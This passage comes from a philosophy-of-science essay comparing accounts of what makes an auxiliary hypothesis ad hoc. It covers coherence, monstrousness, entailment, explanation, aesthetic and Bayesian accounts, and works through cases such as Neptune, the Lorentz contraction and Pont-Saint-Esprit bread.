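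Scott's own account does not require connected problems. She holds that scientists act ad hoc when they accept a hypothesis that T, E and the auxiliaries they have kept neither imply nor make highly probable. Linus fails this test, because tiny holes in the glass or a vapour from the mercury would also have explained the space. He could have entertained the funiculus, but he had no grounds for accepting it. Unfortunately, the bread exemption passes, because it follows from what we already accept. If all bread nourishes unless something interferes, and the village's bread poisoned people, then this bread was an exception.

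## Unification and coherence: does the hypothesis fit the theories around it?

Leplin expected a satisfactory repair to help with a theory's other problems too. Several philosophers base their whole test on a similar idea, that an auxiliary hypothesis is legitimate if it belongs with the theory and ad hoc if it doesn't. They disagree about what "belonging" means, and some of their proposals have trouble classifying even the Neptune hypothesis.

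### Explaining many facts with few assumptions

Philip Kitcher argued that a good explanation unifies, which roughly means that it accounts for many phenomena with few basic assumptions. An ad hoc repair would do poorly by this standard, since it adds an assumption and accounts for only one more fact. Ernan McMullin, writing about Copernicus, similarly thought that a theory is more likely to be true if it makes causal sense of a whole series of facts about the planets than if it leaves them unexplained.

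Smid also associates this view with Marc Lange, who was replying to an example by Patrick Maher that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes. Someone watches 99 tosses of a coin, which show no apparent pattern, and then states a theory consisting of those 99 results in order, followed by heads on the hundredth toss. Someone else states the same theory before the first toss and gets the first 99 results right. Most people would trust the second person more about the last toss. She had less than one chance in 10²⁹ of guessing all 99 correctly, so she probably knows something about the coin.

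Maher used the example to argue that evidence can support a theory more strongly when someone predicts it than when someone fits the theory to it afterwards. Lange replied that the order of events matters only indirectly. The first person's theory looks like a hundred unrelated claims joined by "and", so its success with 99 of them gives us no reason to believe the last. If the tosses had alternated between heads and tails, we would expect the next one to continue the pattern, even if nobody had predicted it. Peter Lipton similarly wrote that a theory fudged to fit the data becomes "more like an arbitrary conjunction", but admitted that he could not say exactly what makes one theory more fudged than another.

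The exemption for the bread of Pont-Saint-Esprit fits this description well, since it joins a claim about one village to a claim about everywhere else. But the description also fits some hypotheses that aren't ad hoc and excludes some that are.

Smid takes an example from set theory. Early set theorists assumed that every predicate defines a set, as "is red" defines the set of red things. Bertrand Russell found that the predicate "is not a member of itself" leads to a contradiction, because the set it defines would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. The single rule that every predicate defines a set, except those that lead to a contradiction, deals with Russell's paradox and all similar ones. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig nevertheless call it "clearly ad hoc", and Smid agrees. But Neil Tennant defended a rule of the same form about truth, arguing that it was informative.

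A defender of unification could reply that the rule only looks general, because it identifies the bad predicates by the trouble they cause without explaining why they cause it. Two predicates that are harmless separately may also be contradictory together, and the rule doesn't determine which to exempt. I think this reply is fair, but anyone who makes it concedes that covering many cases with one assumption is not enough.

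Hooke's law is a counterexample to the claim that a hypothesis is ad hoc if it makes a theory less unified. The law holds only up to a material's elastic limit, which differs between materials. The restricted law covers fewer cases than the original and needs a separate number for each material, so it seems less unified. But engineers need these numbers to design bridges, and Smid knows of nobody who has called them ad hoc.

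Schindler (2018), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Argument from Coherence*, also rejects a lack of unity as the criterion. One reason he gives, in the earlier paper, is that assumptions are hard to count. Suppose two theories account for the same facts, but one needs an extra hypothesis to do so. We would prefer the other and want to call it more unified. But as Duhem showed, both theories need many auxiliary hypotheses, and the one with the extra hypothesis may still have fewer assumptions in total. We could count only the fundamental assumptions, but Worrall looked for a principled way to pick these out and concluded that there wasn't a good one.

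### A reason from theory

Schindler proposes to ask whether accepted theories give us a reason to believe the hypothesis. Let H be a hypothesis that someone introduces to save a theory T from refutation by data E, and let B be the accepted background theories. (H is the replacement auxiliary, A′.) H is ad hoc if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- E is evidence for H.
- H appears arbitrary, in that it coheres neither with T nor with B. That is, neither T nor B gives good reason to believe H rather than its negation. If H gives some quantity a particular value, neither gives good reason to believe that value rather than another.

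The evidence condition is trivial, since people introduce such hypotheses to account for E. Whether a hypothesis is ad hoc therefore depends entirely on the coherence condition. To cohere with a theory, H must be consistent with it, and the theory must also provide a reason for H. Schindler allows for several kinds of reason. H may follow deductively from the theory, or the theory may explain why H is true or rule out the alternatives.

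He also requires T or B to have empirical support of its own before the reasons it provides count as good. Otherwise anyone could invent a theory to justify a repair. For example, a believer who says that God placed fossils in the rocks might add a theory that God likes to test people's faith. That theory would lead us to expect the fossils, but its only purpose would be to do so.

Evidence for H alone is never enough to keep it from being ad hoc, because the reasons must come from a theory. The bread exemption is true but ad hoc, since no theory gives a reason to single out that village in that month, though medical theory does give a reason to expect harm from ergot.

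Schindler's test requires knowing what the accepted theories say and how well observation supports them, but no new experiments. The test also partly explains why we should believe ad hoc hypotheses less, since H gains some of T's credibility when T is well supported and gives a reason to believe H. Schindler thinks coherence affects how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis but doesn't replace that evidence. Coherence also comes in degrees, so a hypothesis can be more or less ad hoc, and scientists may reasonably disagree about which links matter most.

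Smid objects that the definition applies only when an observation threatens a theory, so it doesn't cover the rule for sets, which deals with a paradox. That seems easy to fix by letting E stand for any problem. Smid also argues that a hypothesis can be ad hoc even if it can be deduced from the theory, since a deduction may not explain anything.

### Why Mercury and Venus stay near the Sun

Schindler's main illustration is Copernicus's criticism of Ptolemaic astronomy. Mercury never appears more than about 28 degrees from the Sun, and Venus never more than about 47. In Ptolemy's system, each planet moves on an epicycle whose centre travels around the Earth. To keep the two planets near the Sun, Ptolemaic astronomers stipulated that the centres of their epicycles always lie on the line from the Earth to the Sun. Nothing else in their theory, or in the accepted theories of the time, gave a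 reason for this, so the stipulation is ad hoc by Schindler's definition.

In Copernicus's system, the two planets stay near the Sun because their orbits lie inside the Earth's. Suppose that the orbits are circles, that the Earth is at a distance R from the Sun and that Venus is at a smaller distance r. The angle between Venus and the Sun, seen from the Earth, is greatest when the line of sight just touches Venus's orbit. The Sun, Venus and the Earth then form a right-angled triangle, and the greatest angle θ is given by

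sin θ = r/R.

Since r is less than R, the angle can never reach 90 degrees. The observed limit of 47 degrees also implies that Venus is about 0.73 times as far from the Sun as Earth is.

Schindler concludes that the Copernican system gives excellent reasons to believe that the orbits of Mercury and Venus lie inside the Earth's. That seems a little too generous. The claim that the planets circle the Sun doesn't imply which orbits are inside the Earth's, and the fact that Venus stays near the Sun is an obvious reason to put its orbit there. The advantage is that Copernicus had fewer options than Ptolemaic astronomers. In his system, a planet inside the Earth's orbit must stay near the Sun, and a planet outside it must sometimes appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun, as Mars does. Ptolemaic astronomers could have let the centre of Venus's epicycle travel at any speed.

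Copernicus compared the Ptolemaic astronomers to an artist who takes the hands, feet and head from different models, producing "a monster rather than a man". He can't have been objecting to epicycles, because he used many himself. Schindler takes the remark as evidence that scientists who object to ad hoc hypotheses are objecting to a lack of coherence. This is only modest evidence, because Copernicus was criticising a whole system and didn't use the term "ad hoc", and Schindler grants that the example also fits the accounts based on independent testability and independent support.

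### Neptune, distant stars and the contraction

Schindler argues that the Neptune hypothesis was never ad hoc, because Newtonian mechanics and the irregularities in Uranus's orbit together gave good reasons to believe in another planet. By the same reasoning, the Vulcan hypothesis was not ad hoc either. This agrees with Leplin's reading of the historical record.

But the phrase "given the irregularities" matters, because Newton's laws alone give no reason to think that there are eight planets rather than seven. They give one only when combined with the anomaly and the assumption that the laws themselves are not at fault. If Schindler allows T to be combined with E in this way, many other repairs also have a reason behind them.

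If the Earth moves around the Sun, the stars should seem to shift slightly during the year, an effect called parallax. Nobody saw this until the nineteenth century, and Copernicus explained its apparent absence by supposing that the stars were much farther away than people thought. That distance follows from a moving Earth and no visible shift, by the same kind of inference that led to the discovery of Neptune. Yet Schindler calls the hypothesis ad hoc, because it did not cohere with the background theories of the time.

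That verdict is hard to reconcile with his definition, which says that a hypothesis is not ad hoc if either T or B gives good reason to believe it. He could reply that Copernicus's theory did not yet have enough support to give good reasons, or he could also require H to fit the background theories. The second option would make some true hypotheses ad hoc because the accepted theories are wrong. Schindler would probably not mind this, since he thinks the Copernican system needed several ad hoc assumptions at first but was still much less ad hoc than Ptolemy's.

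The contraction hypothesis raises the same difficulty. If light travels through an ether at rest, Michelson and Morley's fringes do not move, and the other assumptions hold, then the relative lengths of the arms must have changed. Lorentz told Einstein in 1915 that the contraction was the only possible explanation. So the ether theory and the null result together gave a reason to believe in the contraction, just as Newton's laws and the path of Uranus gave a reason to believe in Neptune. Schindler still calls the contraction hypothesis ad hoc, at least in its early form.

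I think the background theories explain the difference better than T does. Astronomers knew that planets existed and disturbed one another, and according to Bamford they had no theoretical objection to one at a moderate distance beyond Uranus. But physicists knew of no other case of a solid body shortening because it moved through the ether. Lorentz tried to supply the missing support by arguing from molecular forces, which he assumed respond to motion as electric forces do.

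Schindler concludes that Lorentz gave some theoretical reasons but not good ones, partly because electric forces alone cannot hold a body in balance at rest. This seems right, but the demand for empirical support does not explain it, because Lorentz's theory of electric forces was well supported. His step from electric forces to molecular ones was weak, since no accepted theory justified it. So a reason can be poor because the theory behind it lacks support or because the inference from that theory is weak, and Schindler says little in his definition about how strong the inference must be.

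Lorentz had doubts about this step. Smid reports that Lorentz called the assumption "bold" and elsewhere said it could not be pronounced "either plausible or inadmissible". In *The Theory of Electrons*, Lorentz said only that molecular forces probably travel through the ether in a way "more or less resembling" electromagnetic ones. That gives some reason to expect a moving body to change its dimensions. But Schindler also asks for a reason to expect the particular amount of change, and a rough resemblance does not imply a contraction by exactly √(1 − v²/c²). Holton counted at least eleven additional hypotheses in Lorentz's attempt to derive the contraction.

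That Lorentz answered the charge with a theoretical argument supports Schindler's account. But Elie Zahar thought the argument succeeded, because both kinds of force were states of the same ether, and concluded that the hypothesis was not ad hoc. So two people can accept the same criterion and still disagree about the case if one finds an analogy more convincing than the other does.

### Measuring whether the parts belong together

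Votsis wants a rule precise enough for a machine to apply, since computers are taking over more scientific work. He gives up on defining "ad hoc" and instead measures monstrousness, a fault that many ad hoc hypotheses have and that he names after the creature in *Frankenstein*. A hypothesis is monstrous to the extent that its parts are unrelated to one another.

He calls two parts disjointed if, leaving out trivial consequences, the following is true of every consequence of one and every consequence of the other:

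- They have no true content in common, even in part.
- The truth of one does not change the probability of the other. These probabilities are objective, such as how often two kinds of event really occur together, and do not depend on anyone's opinion.
- They do not jointly imply any basic fact about the world that neither implies alone.

To score a hypothesis, one divides its content in two in every possible way and compares the consequences of the two parts in pairs. The score is the proportion of pairs that are disjointed. For example, "this is a white swan and that is a white dwarf" (a kind of small, dense star) gets a high score, while "this is a white swan and that is a white swan" gets a low one because its two claims are related.

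This addresses the conjunction problem better than Popper's test did. Attaching the law of free fall to the story about Zeus and lightning makes the hypothesis more monstrous. The score takes every division of the content into account, so it doesn't matter whether the content is written as one sentence or two. Votsis also uses disjointedness to limit what evidence can support. A flash of lightning confirms that the sky sometimes lights up, but that support does not spread to the claim that Zeus exists.

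Votsis admits that the measure is impractical as it stands because we rarely know the objective probabilities. He suggests that we could at least check the logical relations between the parts for hints about the score. He also concedes that the measure ignores how strongly two parts are related, and it works only if there are finitely many ways to divide the content.

Even with perfect information, the measure might understate how ad hoc some repairs are. The ether theory alone predicts that Michelson and Morley's fringes will move, and the contraction hypothesis alone predicts nothing about them. Together they imply that the fringes will stay still, so they have a connection of the third kind. Any auxiliary that predicts the anomaly when combined with the core theory will gain some credit in this way. The credit may be small, because the score depends on all the pairs, but the contraction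 hypothesis also refers to the speed of light and to motion through the ether. It is therefore probably not very monstrous, even though it is the standard example of an ad hoc hypothesis.

### Does the theory imply the repair?

When an observation contradicts a theory, scientists can give up the theory, accept a new auxiliary hypothesis, or live with the conflict until they know more. Scott calls the act of accepting an auxiliary ad hoc if the scientists should have done one of the other two instead. The geologist Alexander du Toit, for example, defended continental drift by proposing that radioactive heat melted the ocean floor at the edges of the continents. Scott thinks du Toit could have investigated this idea but should not have accepted it, because people knew almost nothing about the ocean floor.

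Her test has four steps.

1. List the auxiliary hypotheses that the scientists accepted when the anomaly appeared.
2. Find each minimal group of these that contradicts the anomaly when combined with the core theory, and remove the whole group. To remove only one member would be an arbitrary choice.
3. Remove any remaining auxiliaries that conflict with the new hypothesis.
4. Ask whether the core theory, the anomaly and the auxiliaries that are left entail the new hypothesis, or entail that it is highly probable. If they do, accepting it is not ad hoc.

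The test takes the core theory for granted, so a repair can pass even if the theory is very bad. Scott's example is the Pre-Adamists, who believed that God created the first humans at the time the Bible implies, but also accepted carbon dating. When they learned of older human-like fossils, they concluded these came from creatures without souls. Scott says this conclusion was not ad hoc, because their other beliefs left them no alternative. Schindler would probably disagree, since a theory without empirical support cannot supply good reasons for a repair.

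Scott says that the Neptune hypothesis passes the test, because the laws of motion and gravity entail that there is a mass where Neptune is. But if we follow her second step strictly, the hypothesis seems to fail. The prediction for Uranus depended on the number of known planets, their masses and positions, and the assumption that no other force was acting. All of these belong to the group that conflicts with the anomaly, so we have to remove them. Newton's laws and the path of Uranus do not then entail an eighth planet, because astronomers might have had the wrong mass for Saturn, or some unknown force might have been acting on Uranus.

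We could relax the step by removing only the assumption that there are seven planets. The remaining assumptions then imply that some unseen mass is disturbing Uranus, though it might not be a single planet. But Linus could ask for the same treatment. If he may keep the assumptions that glass has no holes and that mercury gives off no vapour, he can rule out Scott's alternatives to his funiculus.

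A better version of the test would let scientists keep an auxiliary if they have good independent evidence for it. The Neptune hypothesis might then pass, since astronomers had reasons to trust their figures for the known planets. Linus would have to show equally good reasons for ruling out holes and vapours. But the test would then depend on how well the evidence supports each auxiliary, which is not a factor in Scott's rule for removing them.

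## Ad hocness as failed explanation, or as a matter of taste

Schindler and Scott ask whether scientists had good reason to believe a repair. Smid asks whether the repair explains anything, which is a different matter. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain has good reason to believe that it is raining, but her seeing the rain doesn't explain why it is raining. After the poisonings, everyone had good reason to believe that the bread of Pont-Saint-Esprit did not nourish. Exempting that bread from the claim that bread nourishes still seems suspicious, because the exemption gives no clue why the bread didn't nourish.

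### Smid's definition

According to Smid, a solution to a problem is ad hoc if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The solution is not explanatory, because (a) it does not diagnose the problem or (b) no good explanation backs it.
2. It is reasonable to demand a solution that diagnoses the problem and has a good explanation behind it.

A diagnosis explains how a problem arose. An explanation backs a solution if it shows how the solution solves the problem. Smid admits that the distinction is artificial, since a diagnosis is itself a kind of explanation, but he uses four repairs to the theory of bread to show that a repair can have one without the other.

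- The exemption has no diagnosis and no explanation behind it.
- The ergot repair has a diagnosis, but most people would still wonder why ergot stops bread from nourishing, so the repair lacks backing.
- The poison repair excludes bread that contains a poison and adds that this bread contained one. Nobody needs to ask why poisoned bread is bad for people, so the repair has backing. But its diagnosis is arguably too general, since there are many poisons.
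- The last repair combines the other two. All bread nourishes unless it contains a poison, ergot is a poison, and this bread contained ergot. This repair is not ad hoc.

The ergot repair is usually the example of a good one, despite the fault found with it here. The health officials who blamed ergot presumably knew that it was poisonous, so for them the second and fourth repairs were the same. By Smid's definition, then, whether a repair is ad hoc depends partly on what people already know.

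The Neptune hypothesis does well on this test. It explained how the anomaly arose, and the law of gravitation explained how an unseen planet could disturb Uranus. The Vulcan hypothesis also does well. Smid treats falsity as a separate fault, so a repair can have a false diagnosis without being ad hoc.

### Paradoxes and axioms

Smid thinks philosophers call things ad hoc even more often than scientists do, and he wants one definition for both. "Begging the question" and "special pleading" mean the same thing in physics as in history, so he expects the same of "ad hoc". The term can't mean "untestable" in philosophy or mathematics, because nearly every hypothesis in those fields would then be ad hoc.

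The Church–Fitch paradox is his main example. Some antirealists, who think that truth depends on what people could find out, hold that every truth can be known. The paradox turns this into something absurd:

1. Suppose that q is true but nobody knows it.
2. Then the statement "q, and nobody knows that q" is also true.
3. If every truth can be known, someone could know this whole statement.
4. That person would know q, and would also know that nobody knows q.
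5. Whatever people know is true, so nobody would know q, which contradicts step 4.

So if every truth can be known, there are no truths that nobody knows. Neil Tennant responded by restricting the principle. He called a statement anti-Cartesian if a contradiction follows from the assumption that someone knows it, and held that only the other truths can be known. The statement in step 2 is anti-Cartesian, so the argument fails at step 3.

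Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig called Tennant's restriction ad hoc. They wanted him to find a feature of truth, as antirealists understand it, that explains why certain truths are unknowable. Tennant replied that his restriction was general and informative. Igor Douven agreed with Hand and Kvanvig that the restriction needed a further reason, but he thought the reason could concern something other than truth, such as knowledge. He argued that nobody can consistently believe an anti-Cartesian statement, which explains why nobody can know one. The same idea helps with a version of Moore's paradox, the puzzle of why it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it."

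Smid points out that Douven defends the restriction by explaining it rather than by saying how much it covers. That supports Smid's account, but Douven also requires a reason for the restriction other than its ability to solve the paradox. This is the old demand for independent support, adapted to philosophy, so the example doesn't support an account based on explanation alone.

The example also shows that people can disagree about what counts as a diagnosis. Smid first says that Tennant has diagnosed the paradox, because Tennant blames it on anti-Cartesian statements. Later he says that excluding whatever leads to a contradiction does not diagnose a problem, but a statement is anti-Cartesian because it leads to a contradiction.

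Set theory raises a similar dispute. To avoid Russell's paradox, mathematicians gave up the rule that every predicate defines a set and adopted the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, which allow fewer sets. Christopher Menzel complained that Ernst Zermelo's only justification for his restriction was that it avoided the paradoxes, and wanted to know why Russell's set does not exist.

George Boolos answered with the iterative conception, on which sets form in stages and the members of each set come from earlier stages. No stage can then produce a set of all the sets that are not members of themselves, because later stages always form more such sets. Boolos concluded that the axioms were not ad hoc. But he admitted that one of them, replacement, does not follow from the iterative conception, and he defended it by its useful consequences.

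Penelope Maddy rejects the demand for a deeper explanation of axioms. She thinks mathematicians can justify them by their simplicity and power, as long as no contradiction appears. She doesn't discuss ad hocness, but Smid reads her as denying his second condition. She and Menzel could therefore agree about every theorem and still disagree about whether the axioms are ad hoc.

### What is it reasonable to demand?

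Smid says he has no theory of when it is reasonable to demand an explanation, so the second condition can decide a case even though he gives no rule for applying it. He thinks, for example, that chemists may reasonably ask why ergot is poisonous, while historians perhaps may not.

Smid thinks that the contraction hypothesis diagnosed the missing fringe shift, since a shortened arm would account for it, but had no good explanation itself. Lorentz tried to explain the contraction with an argument about molecular forces, but was not satisfied with it. Schindler largely agrees with Smid, but thinks Lorentz lacked a good reason to believe in the contraction rather than a good explanation of it. The case doesn't show which of them is right, because the molecular argument would have supplied both if it had worked.

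Lorentz also remarked that Einstein "simply postulates" what Lorentz had deduced with some difficulty. If every unexplained assumption made a solution ad hoc, Einstein's would be ad hoc too. Smid could reply that physicists may reasonably ask why a moving rod gets shorter, but not why the laws of nature are the same for all observers in steady motion, because a theory has to start somewhere. But Hans Reichenbach thought Einstein's contraction needed a theory of matter as much as Lorentz's did.

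Someone could defend the bread exemption in the same way, by calling it a basic fact that bread did not nourish in that village that month. This is hard to accept because we know the effects of food depend on what is in it. But then we are using accepted background theories to judge whether a demand for explanation is reasonable, as Schindler does. In a subject with few accepted theories, it is much harder to say which facts need explaining.

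Smid's definition also refers to a *good* explanation. We can often tell without a theory of explanation that a repair explains nothing, as with the bread exemption. But some bad repairs do offer explanations. If the sea is rough because a god is angry, we know how the roughness arose, and angry gods might well stir up the sea. To call this repair ad hoc, we need an account of what makes the explanation bad.

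Smid thinks there are so many definitions of "ad hoc" because people have different ideas of good explanation. Popper thought that good explanations were falsifiable, so he took ad hoc hypotheses to be the untestable ones. Smid suggests that other accounts could fill the gap in his own by specifying what makes an explanation bad. It might be bad because it leaves a theory's deeper problems untouched, as Leplin thought, or because it does not cohere with accepted theories, as Schindler thinks. But anyone who borrows one of these accounts also takes on its difficulties.

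Smid's account only partly meets the epistemic demand. He says that ad hoc solutions are bad because theories are supposed to explain things, not just list facts. That is a reason to want a better theory, but concluding that the ad hoc one is less likely to be true also requires assuming that better explanations are more often true.

### Holton on the scientist's feeling

In *Thematic Origins of Scientific Thought*, the historian Gerald Holton (1988) distinguishes the private work of trying out ideas from the published science that logicians study. He thinks philosophers should look for ad hocness in the private work. When scientists call a hypothesis ad hoc at that stage, he holds, they are making an "essentially aesthetic judgment". Making such judgments well takes experience of research, which no rule can replace.

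Holton's evidence includes lists of the words that scientists used for the ad hoc hypotheses they accepted and rejected. Some of the words, such as "ugly" and "appealing", express taste. But "plausible", "likely", "improbable" and several others are about whether a hypothesis is true. This suggests that scientists were often judging how far to believe a hypothesis, even if they couldn't say exactly how they had reached the judgment.

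Holton also argues that the same hypothesis can be ad hoc for one person and not for another. In 1889 FitzGerald suggested the contraction as "almost the only hypothesis" that could reconcile Michelson and Morley's result with Fresnel's ether. In 1894 Lorentz described it to FitzGerald as a hypothesis that FitzGerald had imagined to account for the result. FitzGerald wrote back that he had been preaching it as a doctrine and that the experiment proved it. Holton concludes that in 1894 the hypothesis was ad hoc for Lorentz but no longer for FitzGerald.

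The letters show that FitzGerald had become more confident in the contraction, but he had no new experiment to support it, and his confidence did not make the hypothesis any better. He may simply have been wrong. Holton's point about context is more convincing. Einstein did not introduce his two postulates to explain Michelson and Morley's result, so they were not ad hoc with respect to that experiment. But he cited little support for them in 1905, so Holton thinks they were ad hoc with respect to relativity theory as a whole. This makes "ad hoc" a relative term, but not a subjective one, because historians can check why Einstein introduced the postulates.

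### Hunt's conclusion

J. C. Hunt goes further in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, concluding that the term "ad hoc" is unhelpful because scientists have no established definition of it and rely on their own aesthetic senses. A further complaint is that scientists can withdraw the charge when new data arrive. Schindler quotes Hunt's view that in the end there are "only hypotheses". The difficulty philosophers have had in defining the term gives this view some support. Holton recalls that Grünbaum once announced a clear distinction between logically and psychologically ad hoc hypotheses, but had to withdraw it after the philosopher Carl Hempel criticised it.

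Taste influences which theories scientists adopt. According to *We Shall Have to Make the Best of It* (2005), aesthetics was an important reason the cosmologist Dennis Sciama adopted the steady-state model, in which the universe is eternal and never changes on the largest scales. But this doesn't show that scientists express only taste when they call a hypothesis ad hoc.

The complaints about the Higgs mechanism are good evidence that ad hocness is not a matter of taste. Friederich, Harlander and Karaca (2013), in *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the Higgs mechanism*, reply to Hunt that these complaints rest on principles that physicists can justify. One is that composite things should be responsible when a symmetry breaks, as pairs of electrons are in a superconductor. This holds in every known case apart from the Higgs, so physicists were generalising from experience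 when they objected to a fundamental Higgs field.

Some physicists began to doubt another principle, which opposes finely adjusted quantities, when the Large Hadron Collider found no sign of new physics that would make the adjustment unnecessary. So evidence affected a standard that Hunt would consider a matter of taste.

A related complaint may have been a mistake. The physicist K. Moriyasu compared the Higgs field to an old-fashioned ether, because physicists usually describe it as having a non-zero average value in empty space. Friederich and colleagues answer that this value depends on which of several equivalent mathematical descriptions one chooses, so it is not a physical quantity. They know of nobody who used "ad hoc" for this complaint, but it is the same sort of objection, and one can answer it with an argument.

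Even an aesthetic judgment may be a guide to truth. McAllister (1989), in *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason*, proposes that scientists form their aesthetic criteria by induction, and that these criteria lag behind as theories get closer to the truth. If so, a physicist's sense that a hypothesis is contrived reflects what past successful theories were like. That sense would be least reliable when a theory is unlike its predecessors, which is when scientists argue most about what is ad hoc.

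### Error and patching

Schindler replies to the sceptics that some of the scientists who disagree about whether a hypothesis is ad hoc may be mistaken. On his account, different scientists may reasonably care more about different links between a hypothesis and accepted theories, but whether those links exist is not up to them. Smid can also explain disagreement, since people may differ about how good an explanation is or whether anyone needs one.

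These replies show that disagreement is compatible with an objective standard, but they don't show that one exists. Smid's reply is the weaker one because he gives no rule for deciding which demands are reasonable. If Menzel and Maddy disagree about which demands are reasonable and nothing could settle it, Hunt can say that they merely have different tastes in explanation.

Schindler also warns that if scientists could patch any theory at will, they would have no rational way to choose between theories that fit the data. This is a strong objection to the claim that there are "only hypotheses", because scientists plainly don't treat all repairs as equally good. But it shows only that some repairs must count against a theory. Hunt could accept this and still argue that scientists can explain what is wrong with a bad repair without the term "ad hoc", for instance by pointing out how improbable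 it makes the theory.

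## Bayesian accounts: what a rescue costs the theory

If a bad repair is one that makes a theory improbable, we should be able to say how improbable. Bayesians try to do this by treating the probability of a claim as a person's degree of belief in it, from 0 if she is sure it is false to 1 if she is sure it is true. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, describes Frank Ramsey's proposal that we can discover these degrees from the bets people accept. For example, someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5 will bet on it at even odds or better.

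Bayes' theorem is the rule for changing these degrees when evidence arrives. P(T) is the prior, the probability of the theory T before the evidence E. P(E | T) is the likelihood, the probability of E if T is true. P(T | E) is the posterior, the probability of T once we know E. According to the theorem,

P(T | E) = P(E | T)P(T) / [P(E | T)P(T) + P(E | not-T)P(not-T)].

The top line is the probability that T is true and E occurs, and the bottom line is the probability that E occurs whether or not T is true. The posterior is therefore the share of E's probability that comes from cases where T is true. If E is ten times as probable when T is false as when it is true, the odds on T fall by a factor of ten.

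### The likelihood-prior trade-off

Suppose that T and its old auxiliary A rule out E, and that defenders of T replace A with A'. Philosophers have long noticed that such a move both helps and hurts, and Wilcox (2023), in *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, works out the balance. The defenders gain likelihood, because E is much more probable given T and A' than given T alone. They lose prior probability, because

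P(T and A') = P(T) × P(A' | T),

which is less than P(T) unless T was already hopeless or we were already certain of A' given T. Two coins are less likely to land heads together than one of them is to land heads. Wilcox calls this the likelihood-prior trade-off. In his experience, people who patch a belief often behave as though the patch were free so long as it might possibly be true.

He then asks when the trade is worth making. The answer depends on what the rival to T is, and in the simplest case the rival is just that T is false. A' accommodates E successfully if

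P(T and A' | E) / P(not-T | E) ≥ P(T) / P(not-T).

In words, the repaired theory must do at least as well against its rival after the anomaly as the theory alone did before it. If someone picks A' to save T from E and the condition fails, then A' is ad hoc, and the worse the failure the more ad hoc it is. We can simplify the condition by applying Bayes' theorem to both probabilities on the left. P(E) and the two priors cancel, which leaves

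P(E | T and A') × P(A' | T) ≥ P(E | not-T).

Wilcox's main illustration is a version of the Gosse dodge, from the comedian Bill Hicks's story about meeting a creationist who said God planted the fossils to test our faith. If God did so, the fossils are certain to be there, so P(E | T and A') is 1. Wilcox gives the fossils a probability of 0.5 if the Earth is billions of years old, and God's test a probability of 0.01 even if the Earth is young. The repair is ad hoc because 0.01 is less than 0.5, and only the order of the two figures matters. Wilcox suggests that the creationist himself, if he had never heard of fossils, might have thought it very unlikely that a loving God would mislead people so badly.

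An auxiliary hypothesis can also rescue a belief without being ad hoc. Suppose a woman feels ill after taking a medicine she believed was safe, and then remembers that her dinner contained something she is allergic to. She already has good reason to think she had an allergic reaction, so if she blames it for her illness, her confidence that the medicine is safe falls very little.

The condition also explains why a series of repairs is worse than any one of them, which was Poincaré's complaint about Lorentz. Wilcox considers four facts that Darwin used against the view that God created each species separately:

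- Blind insects in American caves resemble other American insects more than they resemble the blind insects in European caves.
- Some geese that live on dry land have webbed feet.
- Organs tend to develop from earlier ones by small steps.
- The human hand, the horse's leg and the bat's wing share one pattern of bones.

A creationist can answer each fact by saying that God wanted it that way. Suppose, as Wilcox does for illustration, that each such wish has a probability of 0.5 and that all four facts together have a probability of 0.2 on Darwin's theory. If the wishes are independent, two of them have a joint probability of 0.25, which is still above 0.2. Three have a joint probability of 0.125 and four about 0.06, so the creationist loses the comparison even though no single wish is far-fetched.

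Wilcox's definition is strict, however. Since A' contradicts A, their probabilities given T cannot add up to more than 1. If T made A 90 per cent likely, no replacement for A can have a probability above 0.1, and every replacement will be ad hoc if the rival gives E a probability of 0.5. This standard requires a theory to survive a failed prediction without any loss. Most critics who call a hypothesis ad hoc mean that the loss is severe, so the degree to which a hypothesis fails the standard matches their complaint better than a yes-or-no verdict.

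### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before anyone sees E, people give T a probability of 0.8. Given T, they give A a probability of 0.9 and A' a probability of 0.05. T and A together rule out E, and T and A' together imply it. T with any other auxiliary gives E a probability of 0.1. If T is false, E has a probability of 0.5.

1. If T is true, E can occur in two ways. A' contributes 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The other auxiliaries have the remaining 0.05 between them and contribute 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. So P(E | T) = 0.055.
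2. The probability that T is true and E occurs is 0.8 × 0.055 = 0.044.
3. The probability that T is false and E occurs is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
4. The posterior of T is 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.1), or 0.31.

The probability of T has fallen from 0.8 to 0.31, although A' accounts for the anomaly perfectly. If A' had a probability of only 0.001 given T, the same calculation would lower the probability of T to 0.08.

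Now suppose scientists think of a new test. If T and A' are both true, the test has a 0.9 chance of succeeding; otherwise it has a 0.01 chance. The test succeeds, so we use the theorem again, with the posteriors from the first round as priors.

| | P(A' given T) = 0.05 | P(A' given T) = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| T before the anomaly | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| T after the anomaly | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| T and A' together after the anomaly | 0.28 | 0.007 |
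| T after the new test succeeds | 0.97 | 0.44 |

Popper's test gives the same result in both columns because A' has the same further consequence in each. A scientist who looked only at the success would treat the two theories alike, yet one is now nearly certain and the other is still more likely false than true. The difference comes entirely from how much belief in A' was justified at the start.

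The example also shows why a repair that predicts the anomaly is better than one that only removes the contradiction. If A' made T compatible with E but left E with a probability of 0.1, the probability of T would fall to 0.07. Strevens sets a similar exercise, asking why an auxiliary that predicts the troublesome evidence tends to do better than one that only insulates the theory from it.

The exemption of the bread of Pont-Saint-Esprit is an extreme case. Given that bread generally nourishes (T), the exemption (A') claims only that this bread did not, which is E itself. So P(E | T and A') is 1, but P(A' | T) is just P(E | T). Their product is P(E | T), so E is no more probable on T than it was before the repair. The ergot diagnosis is different because people already knew what ergot does, so they had a known explanation of how this bread could poison people even though bread normally nourishes.

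### Counting the cost

McGrew (2014), in *On Not Counting the Cost*, locates the harm where Wilcox does but makes the rival's role explicit. On her account, adopting an ad hoc auxiliary goes with a fall in the probability of T because T has to be joined to an A' that was improbable given T, while not-T does not have the same problem.

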